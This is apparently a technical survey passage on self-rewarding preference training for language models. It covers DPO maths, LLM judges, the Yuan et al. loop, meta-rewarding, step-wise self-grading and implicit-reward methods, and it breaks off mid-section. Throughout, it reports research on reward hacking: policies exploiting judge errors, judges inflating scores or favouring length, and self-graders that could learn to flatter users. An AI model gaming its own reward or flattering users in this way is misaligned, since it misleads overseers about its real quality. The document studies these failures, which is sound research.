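# Self-rewarding training, data reweighting and overconfident preference labels

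## Preference training and the place of the model's own judgement

In self-rewarding training, a language model grades its own answers and then learns from the grades. This is a form of preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers. Those comparisons usually come from people or another model. When they come from the model being trained, its errors of judgement become part of the training data, and training can treat a near tie as a certain preference. How much harm this does depends on how training uses each comparison to change the model.

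### From a comparison to a reward

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$. Before preference training starts, the policy has usually learned to predict large amounts of text and then to imitate good answers written by people (supervised fine-tuning). One practical reason to add preference training, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

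A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that, as of its last update, it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The pair records only that preference, not how much better the answer was or whether the rater cared about the name, the caveat or the length.

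To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about how quality produces choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one answer beating another is a sigmoid of the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

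If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a probability of about 0.6 if the difference is 0.4, and about 0.95 if it is 3. Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

The Bradley–Terry model also treats a label as a matter of chance. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe labelling as a biased coin toss, with the Bradley–Terry probability as the bias. If the better answer in a pair has a 0.6 chance of winning, the worse one is marked "chosen" 40% of the time, even if no rater is careless.

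A reward model is a network that estimates the hidden reward. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on many pairs so that chosen answers score above rejected ones. Then they adjust the policy to produce answers that score highly. Chasing the score alone goes badly, because the reward model is only an estimate and the policy can find answers that exploit its errors. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

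$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that divergence. This two-stage procedure of training a reward model and then doing reinforcement learning against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

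### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, scales each one up or down according to reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

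$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

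Each log ratio in the brackets is an implicit reward, which measures on a log scale how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, multiplied by $\beta$. (Rafailov and colleagues include $\beta$ in the implicit reward, which gives the same margin.) The loss is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, where $\sigma(\text{margin})$ is the policy's implied probability that the chosen answer is preferred.

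Set $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used, and suppose that partway through training one pair has these log-probabilities (invented for illustration):

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −38 | +4 |
| Rejected | −40 | −43 | −3 |

The margin is $0.1 \times (4 - (-3)) = 0.7$. The policy gives the chosen answer a 67% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.40. At the start of training, when the policy and reference were identical, the margin was 0, the probability was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

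To get from 67% to 90%, the margin has to reach about 2.2, so the implicit rewards must differ by 22. Relative to the reference model, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one would have to rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If each answer is 200 tokens long, this takes a change of only about 6% in the probability of each token. A small $\beta$ lets a single label move the policy a long way. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds would need to rise only by a factor of 81 to reach the same 90%.

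DPO also has a built-in weighting. Each pair's gradient is scaled in proportion to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.33 for the pair above, and 0.88 for a pair that the policy ranks opposite to its label with a margin of −2. The pairs that most contradict the policy therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The weighting is sensible when the labels are right, but it gives a wrong label extra weight when the policy already had the order right.

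### Who supplies the label

The DPO loss does not depend on where the "chosen" label came from. These labels originally came from people, who often disagree on close calls. The DPO paper's human study of summaries compared two systems with a common opponent. Raters agreed with each other 65% of the time on the system that won 58% of its comparisons, and 87% of the time on the system that won 17%.

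A fixed reward model trained on people's labels can then rate answers in their place. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used an open reward model to score a batch of answers to each prompt, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

A general language model can also be prompted to compare replies. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a "feedback model" a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, and asked it to choose between the replies in a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label. They produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness this way, mixed them with human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a preference model (their term for a reward model) on the result. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale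 and colleagues (2023) compared AI labels with human ones. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels to the same baseline 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

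A language model prompted to score or compare answers is called an LLM-as-a-judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A judge can compare two answers, score one answer alone, or grade against a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found faults that matter when judgements are used as training data. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, though the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure.

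Those judges are long out of date, but the method has spread. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) builds preference pairs from the scores of 1 to 5 that a large model gives for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback developed from pairwise labels to rewards based on written rubrics, which extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

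In all of these arrangements, the judge stays fixed while the policy trains. Yuan and colleagues saw this as a limitation, since a frozen reward model cannot improve, and proposed making the policy its own judge. The policy grades its own answers and trains on the resulting pairs, and the new version grades the next batch. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* that the same parameters do both jobs. Each update to the policy therefore also changes the judge.

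Yuan and colleagues reported that their model's judging improved along with its answers, but training can also change a model's judging in ways that nobody chose. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma-4 model to argue about moral dilemmas, with the model itself judging which arguments were better. Before and after training, they tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated, showing each pair in both orders. On pairs that both versions could decide, the judge picked the human favourite 82.4% of the time before training and 82.2% after. But the share of pairs it left undecided, mostly because its verdict flipped with the order, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, a change that accuracy on the decided pairs doesn't measure.

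A single measurement of a fixed judge's errors stays valid for the same kind of answers, but if the judge changes during training, the measurement may be out of date after the next update.

Some set-ups fall between self-judgement and a separate judge, because the judge is a frozen copy of the model the policy started from. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues on helpful dialogue, the policy's starting checkpoint was the judge, and people still preferred the trained policy to that checkpoint 66% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) also uses a frozen copy of the base model, in a comparison method adapted from self-rewarding training. A frozen copy shares the policy's initial knowledge and blind spots, but training can't change its verdicts.

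How far to trust these methods depends partly on how reliable the training signal is. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve the word "verifier" for an evaluator with a guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, and call everything else a judge. They rank formal verifiers as the strongest signal and a model's unaided assessment of itself as the weakest, and observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order.

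### Who wrote the answers

Whether preference data are on-policy depends on the source of the answers, not the source of the labels. On-policy answers are sampled from the current version of the model being trained, while off-policy answers come from another model or an earlier version of the same one. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, is off-policy for almost anyone who trains on it because a pool of different models, including GPT-4, generated its answers.

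Lanchantin and colleagues explored the continuum between the two by varying how often they refreshed the answer-writing model with the latest weights. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which won 27.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark scored by a model judge. DPO using only the starting model's answers raised this to 53.2%. Refreshing every ten steps raised it to 81.6%, and refreshing at every step raised it to 83.1%. Scores from a second judge were lower but showed the same large gap. The reward model was fixed throughout, so the extra gain came from fresher answers rather than a changing judge.

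Fresh answers aren't always better than static data, though. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that on-policy data were three times as effective as static data for Llama-3 but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The proposed explanation is that a model early in alignment needs variety, which its own samples may lack, while a model further along benefits more from high-quality answers.

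### Bad labels and badly chosen data

A label in a preference dataset can be wrong, or it can overstate how certain the preference is. Zheng and colleagues showed how wrong labels can arise by taking 23 answers that contained lists and adding to each a reworded copy of its own list. The padded answers contained nothing new, yet GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred them 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Training on those verdicts would teach a model to repeat itself. An overstated label is a milder error, such as recording a plain win when the better answer has only a 55% chance of winning.

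Distribution mismatch occurs when a preference dataset omits answers it needs or includes answers in the wrong proportions, and it can do damage even when every label is correct. Suppose the best reply to a medical question is to ask the patient's age, and no answer in the dataset asks. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove, in effect, that DPO does not push a model towards a good answer that never appears in the comparisons. In a real network answers share parameters, so the probability of asking may still shift, but only as a side effect of training on other answers. Proportions matter even when all the answers are present. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three answers and unlimited data drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, in which DPO learns either the desired preference or its opposite depending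 on how often each pair appears.

The two faults need different remedies. A more careful judge can correct the verdict on a padded list, but it can't supply the missing question about the patient's age. In practice, however, one fault can cause the other. Lee and colleagues describe how a reward model goes "stale". It learns from the initial policy's answers, but training moves the policy away from those answers, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything it learned from and its scores become less reliable.

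## The self-rewarding loop: a model that grades its own answers

Yuan and colleagues published their self-rewarding loop in January 2024. Much of the later work keeps their design and tries to fix one part of it.

### One round of the loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, which could continue text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They first trained it on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote several answers to a prompt and ranked them.

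The researchers used the first set, 3,200 prompts with their top-ranked answers, to teach the model to answer, and the second to teach it to grade. Open Assistant has human rankings but no scores or written reasons, so they trained a version of the model on only the first set and had it write both. They kept a grading only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking, and they removed some of the examples with the most common score, 4. This left 1,630 grading examples.

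The model follows a grading prompt to score each answer out of five, adding a point for each criterion met. The first point is for relevance, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth for showing expert knowledge and including nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total.

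This wording made a large difference. Before the model was trained on any grading examples, its scores under the additive prompt ordered pairs of answers as people had 65.1% of the time. Under another five-point prompt, which described each score as a separate level of quality, the model's scores matched people's ordering only 26.6% of the time and correlated negatively with the human rankings.

With the model prepared, a round of the loop goes like this:

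1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in imitation of eight examples.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected". If the two scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new version begins the next round.

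The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Step 4 keeps only the order of the scores, so an answer that averages 4.33 against another's 4.00 gets the same hard label as one that scores 5 against 1.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the recipe with parts removed. Without the grading examples, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and its valid scores converged on 4. Most comparisons therefore ended in ties, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. In another test, the researchers replaced the comparisons with fine-tuning on 11,254 of the model's own answers that had received a perfect score. This brought no improvement over the baseline (29% wins against 30%), so the rejected answers seem to have been essential.

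### What two rounds changed

The paper counts the model trained on the seed examples as its first iteration, so only two of its three iterations involve learning from self-graded answers. The results below are now dated, but they shaped what later papers measured. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Version | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
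|---|---|---|---|
| First (seed examples only) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Second (one round) | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third (two rounds) | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, and the third version ranked above Claude 2 and one of the 2023 GPT-4 releases. But the answers also became 2.3 times as long, and model judges tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Later versions beat the supervised baseline by a growing margin, as they did when GPT-4 was the judge. The gain is therefore less likely to be purely an artefact of the GPT-4 judge, though people can favour longer answers too.

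Most of the model's gain in agreement with human rankings came before it trained on its own judgements, so the figures support a more modest conclusion than the usual claim that this training makes it a better judge. A model trained only to answer agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding grading examples filtered by human rankings raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and the two self-rewarding rounds raised it by another 3.0. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the later gain came from better instruction following in general, since grading is itself an instruction to follow.

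The test also used answers that people had written. In the loop, the judge ranks four answers from the current policy, which may differ far less from one another and may share the judge's mistakes. The loop depends on self-reward fidelity, which is how often the model's reward for its own current answers agrees with a trusted outside reward, and the 81.7% doesn't measure this.

The training did little to improve mathematics. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded out of 10, the combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 over the two rounds, while the score for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also noted that the Open Assistant prompts include few reasoning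 tasks.

The researchers called the results preliminary. They had run three iterations in a single setting, had done no safety evaluation, and left open whether, and under what conditions, reward hacking could occur in the loop. The loop also relied on an outside model, though not for labels. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the latest answers with those from the previous checkpoint, and the researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop each round to avoid overtraining.

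### Judging the judgements

DPO on pairs of answers trains the model to answer, and any improvement in its grading is a side effect. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that this is why the loop saturates quickly, because if the judge doesn't improve, the policy either stops learning or starts to exploit the judge's errors. To address this, they have the same model compare its own gradings and decide which is better, in addition to writing and grading answers.

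The researchers used a smaller and newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and first fine-tuned it on the grading examples from the original paper. Each of the four rounds used 5,000 prompts. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded every answer 11 times. The researchers then used the averaged scores to build pairs of answers, much as before.

For each prompt, the researchers trained the judge using the answer whose 11 scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about that one. The model then compared the written judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. It tended to favour one position, so the researchers gave wins from that position less weight. If the first judgement shown wins 60% of comparisons, a win from first place counts as 0.4 and one from second place as 0.6.

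Next they gave each judgement $m$ a rating $\varepsilon_m$, fitted so that judgement $m$ beats judgement $n$ with probability $\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with judgements in place of answers. They labelled the highest-rated judgement "chosen" and the lowest-rated "rejected", then used DPO to train the model on these pairs alongside the pairs of answers.

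Wu and colleagues also changed how they chose the answers, to stop them from growing longer. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the best and worst scores among the seven answers, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The chosen answer is the shortest one whose score lies in the top band, and the rejected answer is the longest one whose score lies in the bottom band:

$$\text{top: } \big[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}\big] \qquad \text{bottom: } \big[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}\big]$$

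Suppose the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the value in the last round. Every answer scoring at least 4.4 counts as equally good, and the shortest becomes the chosen answer. Every answer scoring at most 4.2 counts as equally bad, and the longest becomes the rejected answer. The method kept answers from getting much longer. They averaged 2,003 characters after four rounds, compared with 1,943 before the first. With $\rho$ set to 0 in the last round, the average was 2,212.

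However, the length rule can produce training pairs that are closer in quality. In this example, the original rule would always pair answers a full point apart, while the length rule can pair answers only 0.2 points apart. DPO receives the same hard label in both cases.

The fairest way to test the effect of training the judge is to compare it with the original loop under the same length control. In the table, "start" is the model after it had learned from the grading examples, and the other columns show the two methods after four rounds. The first row gives the AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user questions.

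| Measure | Start | Training on answers | Training on answers and judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.5% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Arena-Hard | 24.2% | 27.3% | 29.1% |
| Agreement with GPT-4, pairs the tested model picked | 61.7% | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| Agreement with GPT-4, pairs GPT-4 was sure of | 51.5% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 63.2% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

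Most of the AlpacaEval gain came from the ordinary loop. Training the judge added another four points on AlpacaEval and 1.8 on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about two points either way. The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker still. On answers from the starting model, its agreement with GPT-4 rose by one measure but barely differed from the ordinary loop's by another. Its agreement with people reached 66.6% after the second round, then fell back to roughly where it had begun. Wu and colleagues suspect it fell because the model's own answers had drifted too far from the human-written answers in that test.

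They trained the judge only in the first two rounds, because the model's comparisons of judgements had become biased. The model picked the judgement that gave the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. When two judgements gave the same score, it picked whichever came first 87.8% of the time, up from 47.8%. A judge trained on such comparisons learns to give high scores. Its average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

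*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of methods that use a model to judge judgements, lists cost and shared bias among the remaining problems, and both apply here. Eleven gradings for each of seven answers make 77 per prompt, and comparing 11 judgements in pairs and in both orders takes up to 110 more calls to the model. Extra computation does less to fix shared bias. If the model is biased towards longer answers, it is likely to approve a judgement that rewards length, and Wu and colleagues found that it preferred long judgements as well as long answers.

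An outside judge can do worse than the model itself, however. Wu and colleagues tried choosing the pairs of answers with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with four times as many parameters as the policy. The first round reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% using the model's own scores. They thought the reward model's preference for longer answers might explain the difference.

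### Grading one step at a time

The weakness in mathematics has a different source. A long solution can contain nine sound steps and one error, and a single score out of five doesn't show where the error is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first checked how well GPT-4o, a strong model of the time, could grade mathematical solutions. Its scores for whole solutions agreed with human evaluation at a rate of only 0.32, but its choices between two candidates for a single step agreed at a rate of 0.88.

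They therefore rebuilt the loop around individual solution steps. At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares each with the other five. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step, and the solution continues from the chosen step. If all six have the same number of wins, the search goes back one step. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the problem and all earlier steps as the prompt.

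Both steps in a pair continue the same partial solution, so the loss acts on the point where they differ. Training on whole solutions would lower the probability of the correct steps in a rejected solution along with the faulty one.

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds, with 400, 800 and 1,200 problems, on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models already specialised in mathematics. They compared their method with self-rewarding on whole solutions and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks:

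| Model and method | Before the rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

The effect has the same direction at both model sizes, but the averages make it look larger than it is. They give equal weight to every benchmark, including AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. For the 72B model trained on steps, eight more correct answers on those two benchmarks account for about four-fifths of the average gain. On the larger GSM8K and MATH sets, accuracy rose by about one point each. The apparent decline of the whole-solution method at 72B also comes mostly from a few competition problems.

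The judge's accuracy barely changed over the rounds: on 500 held-out comparisons, the 7B model scored 92.8% before and 92.2% after, and the 72B model scored 95.6% both times. Without any training in grading, the same models had scored 57.2% and 73.4%. Almost all of their improvement as judges thus came from the seed examples, which Zhang and colleagues built using other models. They trained a 72B process reward model, which scores individual steps, on PRM800K, a dataset of step-by-step labels for mathematical solutions. They then used it to find pairs of better and worse steps, had OpenAI's o1 judge each pair in both orders, and kept only the pairs where o1 was consistent and agreed with the process reward model.

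The 500 test comparisons went through the same filter, so they include only cases where o1 and the process reward model agree, and the label is their shared verdict. The hard cases on which they differ are missing. High accuracy on this test shows that the judge reproduces its teachers' verdicts on fairly clear cases, but does not show that it can recognise a subtle error in its own reasoning.

Even here, the judge's preferences may have affected the style of the answers. The 72B model's solutions to MATH problems went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, but the average step became 58% longer, so the total length of a solution hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to fewer, longer steps partly to the model's preferences as a judge.

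### Self-judgement in the training of released models

All these experiments used open models and a few rounds of training. It is harder to tell how much commercial developers rely on self-judgement because, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders can see only what developers publish. Two developers have published descriptions of their practice.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It wrote on its Kimi website that the model "acts as its own critic" on tasks whose results no program can verify, such as writing a research report. K2 first learned to judge answers through supervised fine-tuning on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to a prompt, compared them in pairs against written rubrics and ranked them. The core rubrics covered general qualities such as clarity, conversational fluency and an objective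 tone, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction.

Other rubrics were meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer could not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it could not explain why it was a good answer. Without these rules, a model that grades itself could learn to raise its scores by flattering the user or praising its own answers.

Moonshot acknowledged that the rubrics could make K2 sound more certain than a question allowed, because they treated phrases such as "I might be wrong" as padding and favoured a single, decisive answer. This overconfidence is in the answer rather than in the preference label, but overconfident labels can lead to overconfident answers if a judge consistently marks the more assertive of two equally good answers as the winner.

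K2's critic relied on its own verdicts and on mathematics, programming and logic problems, whose answers a program can check. Moonshot continually updated the critic during training using K2's attempts at these problems. Moonshot reasons that a critic corrected on checkable tasks will also become better at judging essays and advice. This is plausible for faults that both kinds of task share, such as a broken argument, but less plausible for tone or originality, because checking the answer to a mathematics problem provides no information about either.

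The developers kept this division of labour for the next version. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), rules score the outcome of reasoning and agentic tasks, while language models called "generative reward models" assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and the look of generated artefacts. The developers used several alternative rubrics to prevent the policy from overfitting to a single one. They also had the older K2 check answers to synthetic visual puzzles. K2.5 was built from a K2 checkpoint, so its predecessor supplied part of its reward.

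In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from the model and the reasons for them. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including example conversations, answers in line with the document, and "rankings of possible responses". Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on this data, so the loop can run across generations of the model.

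In the *Constitutional AI* experiments of 2022, the judge had only one short principle at a time. A judge with a document full of reasons has more guidance in cases that no rule covers, but it also has more to interpret, and its interpretation can affect the next model. Anthropic has not said how much weight the rankings carry in training or which outside checks they go through. The announcement therefore shows that self-judgement is part of the process, but not how closely the process resembles the loop of Yuan and colleagues.

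When a task has a clear outcome, developers can limit how much the model's self-judgement affects its reward. *StraTA* (2026) trains agents for simulated household tasks and online shopping, with a reward based mainly on the outcome of the task. The agent also identifies its own faulty steps, but this self-judgement has a small weight, so the outcome would still dominate the reward if the self-judgements became less accurate. Their accuracy, as judged independently by GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps.

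Open-ended writing has no such outcome. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which studies that case, warns that using either the model itself or a fixed reward model as the judge in training leads to reward hacking, because shortcuts that score well are easy to find. It proposes changing the grading criteria during training so that the policy doesn't keep optimising against the same rubric.

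## Using the model's own probabilities as the reward

A grading prompt requires the model to write out its evaluation, which small models often do badly. Researchers can instead compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. This takes less compute, but it makes the labels depend even more on the model's existing preferences.

### Scoring answers without a grading prompt

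The simplest score is the log-probability of an answer, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which measures how readily the model would write it. The main alternative is DPO's implicit reward, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The two can disagree, as in this invented case:

| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −3 | −4 | −1 |
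| Long | −60 | −55 | +5 |

The short answer has a much higher log-probability, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. The long answer still has the higher implicit reward, because training has made it about 150 times more likely and the short one less likely. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of the advantage an answer gets from being short or conventionally worded.

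Computing an implicit reward takes one pass of the policy and one of the reference model over an existing answer, and neither model has to generate a written evaluation. Scores out of five often tie, but implicit rewards are real numbers and almost never do, so nearly every pair has a preferred answer, however small the difference in reward.

### Why the labels repeat the model's preferences

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, describe this kind of self-rewarding as a single loss that the loop minimises in two alternating steps. Take a pair of answers, and let $m$ be the margin of the first over the second. Let $z$ be 1 if the label marks the first answer as chosen and 0 if it marks the second. The DPO loss for the pair is then

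$$-z \log \sigma(m) - (1-z)\log \sigma(-m)$$

1. In the labelling step, the model stays fixed and each pair gets whichever label makes this loss smaller.
2. In the learning step, the labels stay fixed and the model trains to reduce the loss.

The labelling step always picks the answer with the higher implicit reward. If the margin is 0.7, marking the first answer as chosen gives a loss of 0.40 and marking the second gives 1.10. If the margin is 0.02, the losses are 0.683 and 0.703. The policy's implied probability that the first answer is better is 67% in the first case and 50.5% in the second, but both pairs get the same hard label. The learning step then widens the existing margin. Suppose the model prefers "Jacob Zuma" to "Cyril Ramaphosa" as the name of the South African president. The labelling step marks Zuma as chosen, the learning step makes that answer more likely, and neither step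 uses information from outside the model.

Wang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges, but only in the sense that the loss settles at some value. The labelling step can't raise the loss because it picks the label with the lower loss, and the learning step can't raise it because it minimises it. Since the loss also can't go below zero, it must settle. The same proof would apply to a model with all its preferences backwards. It also treats the loss as the same function throughout, although the real loop samples new answers in each round.

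If the labels only repeat the model's preferences, it may seem odd that training on them changes anything. Wang and colleagues note that training a model simply to reproduce its own reward would indeed leave it where it was, since its current parameters already fit perfectly. The loop moves the model because it adds the preference to a policy that already reflects it. One can see this by putting the implicit reward, multiplied by $\beta$, into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy as the new reference:

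$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The policy repeats the step that took it from the reference model to its current state. If the first step exactly solved the KL-penalized objective for some reward, the second step produces the policy that the same reward would have given with half the KL penalty. Training with hard labels doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it moves the policy in the same direction.

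Any real improvement therefore has to come from applying old preferences to new material. A model trained on labelled pairs that favour clear explanations may also give a high reward to a clear explanation of a topic that none of those pairs covered. Training on that answer can then make clear explanations more common. This works only to the extent that the earlier preferences were good and carry over to the new prompts.

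### Why small models use this route

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of self-labelling on a version of Llama-3 with about 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 3,400 examples from Open Assistant, then ran two rounds of self-rewarding with five answers to each prompt. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, four multiple-choice and one mathematical. These results don't include the extra weight that CREAM gives to labels on which successive versions of the model agree.

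| Source of the labels | Before the rounds | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted grading | 80.24% | 77.62% | 77.17% |
| Implicit reward | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |

Training on prompted grades lowered the model's score by about three points, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the limited ability of models of this size to follow a complicated grading instruction. The main advantage of implicit reward at this size is that it avoided this drop. It gained less than a point and lost some of that in the second round. On GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, the model trained on prompted grades did better, finishing at 78.99% compared with 77.48% for the one trained on implicit reward.

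The effect of training on implicit-reward labels depends on the starting model. With the older Llama-2, two rounds cut average accuracy from 49.35% to 40.08%. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of Llama-3 whose only assistant training was on the Open Assistant examples. Its average went from 34.52% to 33.62% and then to 35.55%. They say that implicit rewards mean little unless earlier training has already aligned the model with what people want.

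### DICE: reusing a preference-trained model

A model that has already been through DPO is a natural place to start, since its implicit reward reflects real preference labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a method called DICE on this idea. They used two such models, Zephyr-7B and a Llama-3-8B, both trained on UltraFeedback. (The DICE paper describes the UltraFeedback labels as human preferences, but they came from GPT-4.)

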